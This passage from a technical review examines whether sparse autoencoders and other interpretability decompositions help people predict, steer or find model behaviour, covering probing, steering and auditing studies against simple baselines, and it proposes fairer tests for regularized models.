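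Borobia and colleagues also matched latents between SAEs, counting two as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Only about 1–4% of latents matched between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, whereas often 50–80% matched between the original and moderately pruned models. The paper treats this gap as evidence that the matches reflect real effects of pruning.

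A simpler possible explanation is that the two SAEs started from the same random directions, since the comparisons between models used seed 0 as the reference. Latents that moved little during training would then match regardless of what the models had in common. This could also explain the paper's most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. In Gemma 3 at 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. A latent that seldom fires gets fewer updates, so it has less chance to move away from its starting direction. Matching seed 0 on the original model with seed 1 on the pruned one would show whether shared starting directions explain these matches.

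The study's causal test has a related problem. The test deleted one latent at a time, and latents with close matches affected the model's predictions no more than latents without them. In the original Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for one group and 0.696 for the other. But each deletion also replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which itself changes the predictions. If the divergence was measured against the model running without the SAE, most of it may come from the reconstruction, which is the same for both groups. Subtracting the divergence caused by the reconstruction alone would show what each latent contributes.

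## Whether the decomposition helps people predict, find or change behaviour

Zhang's pruned vision models became simpler on one measure but not on the others, and the scores alone can't show which measure to trust. A more direct test is whether the decomposition helps someone predict what the model will do on new inputs, find behaviour that nobody was looking for, or change one behaviour without disturbing the rest. A wrong decomposition can fit the examples used to produce it, but it is less likely to pass these tests.

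### Predicting errors from a circuit

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code are the clearest success for a regularizer. One task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. In the circuit they traced by hand, each open bracket activates a detector. An attention head then averages the detector's activation over the context by giving nearly equal weight to every token so far. A second head acts as a threshold, and the model writes two brackets only if the average is high enough.

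An average is an unreliable way to count. In this invented example, the detector is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

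Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and the model made both. They confirmed the long-list error in the unpruned model. This check matters because Drori found that some pruned circuits work differently from the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

This is good evidence that the account of the circuit is right, but weaker evidence for the training method. The circuit was one of three that the researchers chose because they looked simple. Dense models have the same weakness, so anyone who tried long lists on one could have found it without a circuit. To credit the training, a researcher would need to know how often people make equally good predictions from a dense model's circuit, or from no circuit.

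### Latents against ordinary probes

Most tests of usefulness compare SAEs with simpler tools on a single model. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that reads a few of them might learn a concept from less data than one that reads the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

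For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't help on average when data were scarce or one answer was rare. In separate direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

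A good description of a latent can still mislead. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing). On French translations, its AUC was only 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

How often SAE probes beat the baselines depended heavily on how strong the baselines were. SAE probes on the last token beat them on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's maximum over the whole text, but the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe a pattern of promising SAE results disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline.

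At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 on a practically important task, detecting when a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text added to get a model to comply with harmful requests), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data, and about 20 latents together could but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

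The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results. In a comment on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect decomposition might not produce sparse probes that generalize better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs. Smith and colleagues say they have also become less sure that an ideal SAE should do better in this experiment.

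Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though it described the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That seems a better target for studying regularizers too, because the aim is to understand the model rather than the dataset.

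A probing comparison can still be useful if it measures the gap between the scores of sparse and ordinary probes in each model. If a regularizer gives concepts their own latents, the gap should shrink. It would also shrink if the ordinary probe got worse because the regularized model represented the concepts less well, so the comparison should report both scores.

### Steering with latents

*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it writes, to bring a chosen concept into the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods for 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if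 any rating is zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank adaptation | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
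| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

*Difference in means* takes the average activation on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE at both detection and steering with far less work. Using labelled examples to choose latents made the SAE much better at detection but no better at steering, so a latent that reliably responds to a concept may not be a good way to produce it.

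Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAE's poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling latents with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these latents scored below prompting, but on several forums it came close to AxBench's score for low-rank adaptation. However, they kept only the 50 best-matched pairs of latent and tag from each forum, so their result shows only that some latents steer well. AxBench is a harder test because it starts with a concept and then measures whether the SAE can steer towards it.

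A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction to produce its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edited direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Changing activity along this direction activated the second part, which changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

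### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Automated interpretability scores would be a convenient substitute for steering tests if the two agreed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of L0. They scored each SAE's interpretability as in SAEBench and its steering as in AxBench, then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau:

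τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The rank correlation (tau) between the SAEs' interpretability and how well they steered was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Assuming no ties, this means that for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. The agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At L0 values of about 520 and 820, tau was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

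Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, and tau fell to about zero. But this second analysis compared interpretability with each SAE's improvement from the selection, not with its final steering score. An SAE that already steered well may have had less room to improve, which makes the fall to zero less striking. The first analysis alone shows that a regularizer's higher interpretability score is only weak evidence of better control.

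### Finding unknown concepts

Probing and steering both start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified. Its main evidence comes from two earlier studies.

In one study, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines and selected latents that predicted how much engagement a headline received. A language model then described these latents, and the descriptions served as hypotheses to test. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and people rated them as more helpful. In another study, researchers examined a model that had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it". A latent for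 "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it ended with that word. Further interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

Peng and colleagues note that unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for probing or steering. Researchers who get an idea from a latent can test it without using the latent. This explains how SAEs can do worse than simple baselines at probing and steering and still be useful for discovery.

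For regularizers, the rhyme is the more relevant example because it reveals something about the model. The headline study shows what attracts readers, and it could succeed even if the SAE revealed little about how the language model works. Similarly, Smith and colleagues learned from their latents that only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions, a flaw that a probe could have exploited. Discovery needs baselines too, because Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable flaws in their datasets by looking at the text that most activated ordinary probes.

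### Comparing models with human subjects

The best template for using human subjects to compare models is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which predates most of this work. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses about units from nine vision models, using the image-choice task that Colin and colleagues later re-examined. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make units easier to understand, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

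A test of a regularizer needs to give people the same task for every model and include Colin and colleagues' control for answers reached by elimination. But people who can predict when one unit fires are still far from being able to predict what the model will do.

### A test for a regularized model and its baseline

Studies of regularizers seldom include tests like these, partly because many of the models are small and trained on narrow data. A model trained only on children's stories can't follow AxBench's instructions, and it probably has no concept of harmful intent to detect. Human work is also slow; Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each circuit.

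A prediction test would still be possible on small models. A researcher could choose the tasks before looking at any circuits, then give participants a fixed time with one model's decomposition, without telling them which model had the regularizer. Participants would predict the full model's answers on new inputs, including ones likely to cause errors. Other participants would make the same predictions after trying inputs on the model, with no decomposition. These results are invented:

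| Correct predictions | Baseline | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| After trying inputs only | 60% | 70% |
| With the decomposition as well | 68% | 75% |
| Gain from the decomposition | 8 points | 5 points |

People predict the regularized model better even without its decomposition, so the model may simply behave more regularly. Its decomposition improves their accuracy by three percentage points less than the other model's does, but this difference could be noise. With 400 independent predictions behind each percentage, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take nearly 4,000 predictions for each percentage, and the researcher would still need several trained models of each kind.

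To test whether the decomposition helps people find flaws, a researcher could train the same hidden flaw into both models and measure how often people find it with and without the decomposition. To test whether it helps people change behaviour, the researcher could steer each model with its SAE and with difference in means, using concepts that both models represent. The researcher would need to tune the strength of the edits separately for each model, because a regularizer that makes a model more tolerant of errors may also make it harder to steer.

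The choice of tasks can still decide the result. A weight-sparse model may do well on closing brackets and badly on tasks that involve meaning, so a fair set needs to include tasks that weren't chosen for their neat circuits. The judge can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge gave a concept score of zero to some responses that clearly included the target concept. If a regularizer changes a model's writing style, such errors may affect one model more than the other, so people should check a sample of both models' ratings.
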